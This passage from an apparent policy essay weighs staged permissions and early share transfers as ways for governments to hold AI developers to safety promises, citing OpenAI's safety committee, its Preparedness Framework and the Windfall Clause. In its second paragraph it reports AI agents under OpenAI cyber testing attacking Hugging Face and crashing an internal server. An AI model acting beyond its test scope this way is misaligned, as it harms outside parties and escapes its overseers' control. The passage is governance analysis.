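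OpenAI already has a gate of this kind inside the company. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that such a gate can work, though Not For Private Gain points out that little is known about when or why the committee used it.

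The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began before that gate, with models OpenAI was still testing. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber tests three days later. It isn't publicly known whether the safety committee heard about any of this beforehand. A staged system therefore has to start with testing, and people outside the team running a test should decide whether it can resume after an incident.

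The conditions for each step should also be set before the developer reaches it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model is safe to release, left the safeguards for the most dangerous level, "critical," to a later update. In August, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached that level in cyber operations. It restarted its largest training run on August 28 without first updating the framework. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards OpenAI used as improvised. There is also no public evidence that the safety committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff to check them.

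Good conduct at an early step is weak evidence that a developer will behave well later, because it may be waiting for a bigger opportunity. If it could gain $1 billion by misusing this year's permission and $10 billion by misusing next year's, it would behave well this year. A developer that values next year's gains at 90 percent of this year's has reason to wait if the potential gain grows by more than about 11 percent a year. At 11 percent, the gain would take about 44 years to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion. No government will expand permissions that slowly, so inspectors would have to examine the company's systems and plans as well as its record.

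Some permissions may be impossible to divide. Powell considers territory that is a source of military power, such as a mountain pass. States can usually trade land in small pieces because each piece changes the balance of power only a little, but bargaining can break down over a pass that changes it a lot. In the government and developer example, where a struggle would destroy a fifth of the profits, very patient sides could still bargain over a step that changed the government's chance of winning by up to 25 percentage points.

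Permission to use AI to build more powerful AI might shift the balance of power by more than that, and developers would be least willing to wait for it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this kind of self-improvement, and as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. A government could try to split this permission too, for example by allowing small experiments first, but one that worked might be enough to shift the balance.

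A developer's promise to hold back unsafe systems also lasts for as long as it builds new systems, whereas a promise to pay a sum of money ends with the last instalment. A government using staged permissions would therefore need to keep some valuable permission in reserve for as long as the developer keeps building.

### What early transfers cost

A developer that never earns a windfall pays little or nothing under the Windfall Clause, but under a staged plan it transfers shares regardless. If it transferred 6 percent of its shares at the start and ended up worth $200 billion, with good but ordinary profits, its other owners would have given up $12 billion. This is partly an advantage for the public. If ten developers each transferred some shares, the public would own part of whichever one succeeded, without having to guess which one would. But the founders and investors of the other nine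 might reasonably feel that they had paid for a windfall that someone else received.

Early transfers also make it more expensive to raise money. If a developer is about to give away a tenth of its shares, new investors will pay about a tenth less per share, so the developer has to sell 11 percent more shares to raise the same amount. A company with few rivals may be able to tolerate that, but one in a close race could end up with fewer chips than a competitor that promised nothing.

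O'Keefe and colleagues worried that investors would prefer companies that hadn't signed a Windfall Clause, which would be especially harmful if the more responsible companies signed and so became less likely to win. They suggested, among other things, giving new investors a claim on profits that ranks ahead of the public's. But ranking ahead matters mostly when a company can't pay everyone, whereas a windfall promise costs investors the most when the company is doing extremely well. If the new shares were exempt from the promise, the developer could shrink the promise by issuing more of them, and doubling the total number of shares would halve it.

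An open-ended clause is harder for investors to price than a single transfer. After a tenfold rise in Anthropic's value, someone who had held shares from the start would have about 8.9 times their money if the steps compounded, 6.2 times if they used the original baseline, and the full ten times if the board used its discretion to add nothing. These figures ignore any other new shares. Investors who bought at the IPO had to guess which of these outcomes to price in.

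A law that required the same transfer from every developer would remove the advantage of promising nothing, at least among the companies it covered. It would also have to pass soon to be useful, because each year of growth increases what the same percentage costs developers and may leave the government less able to insist on it.
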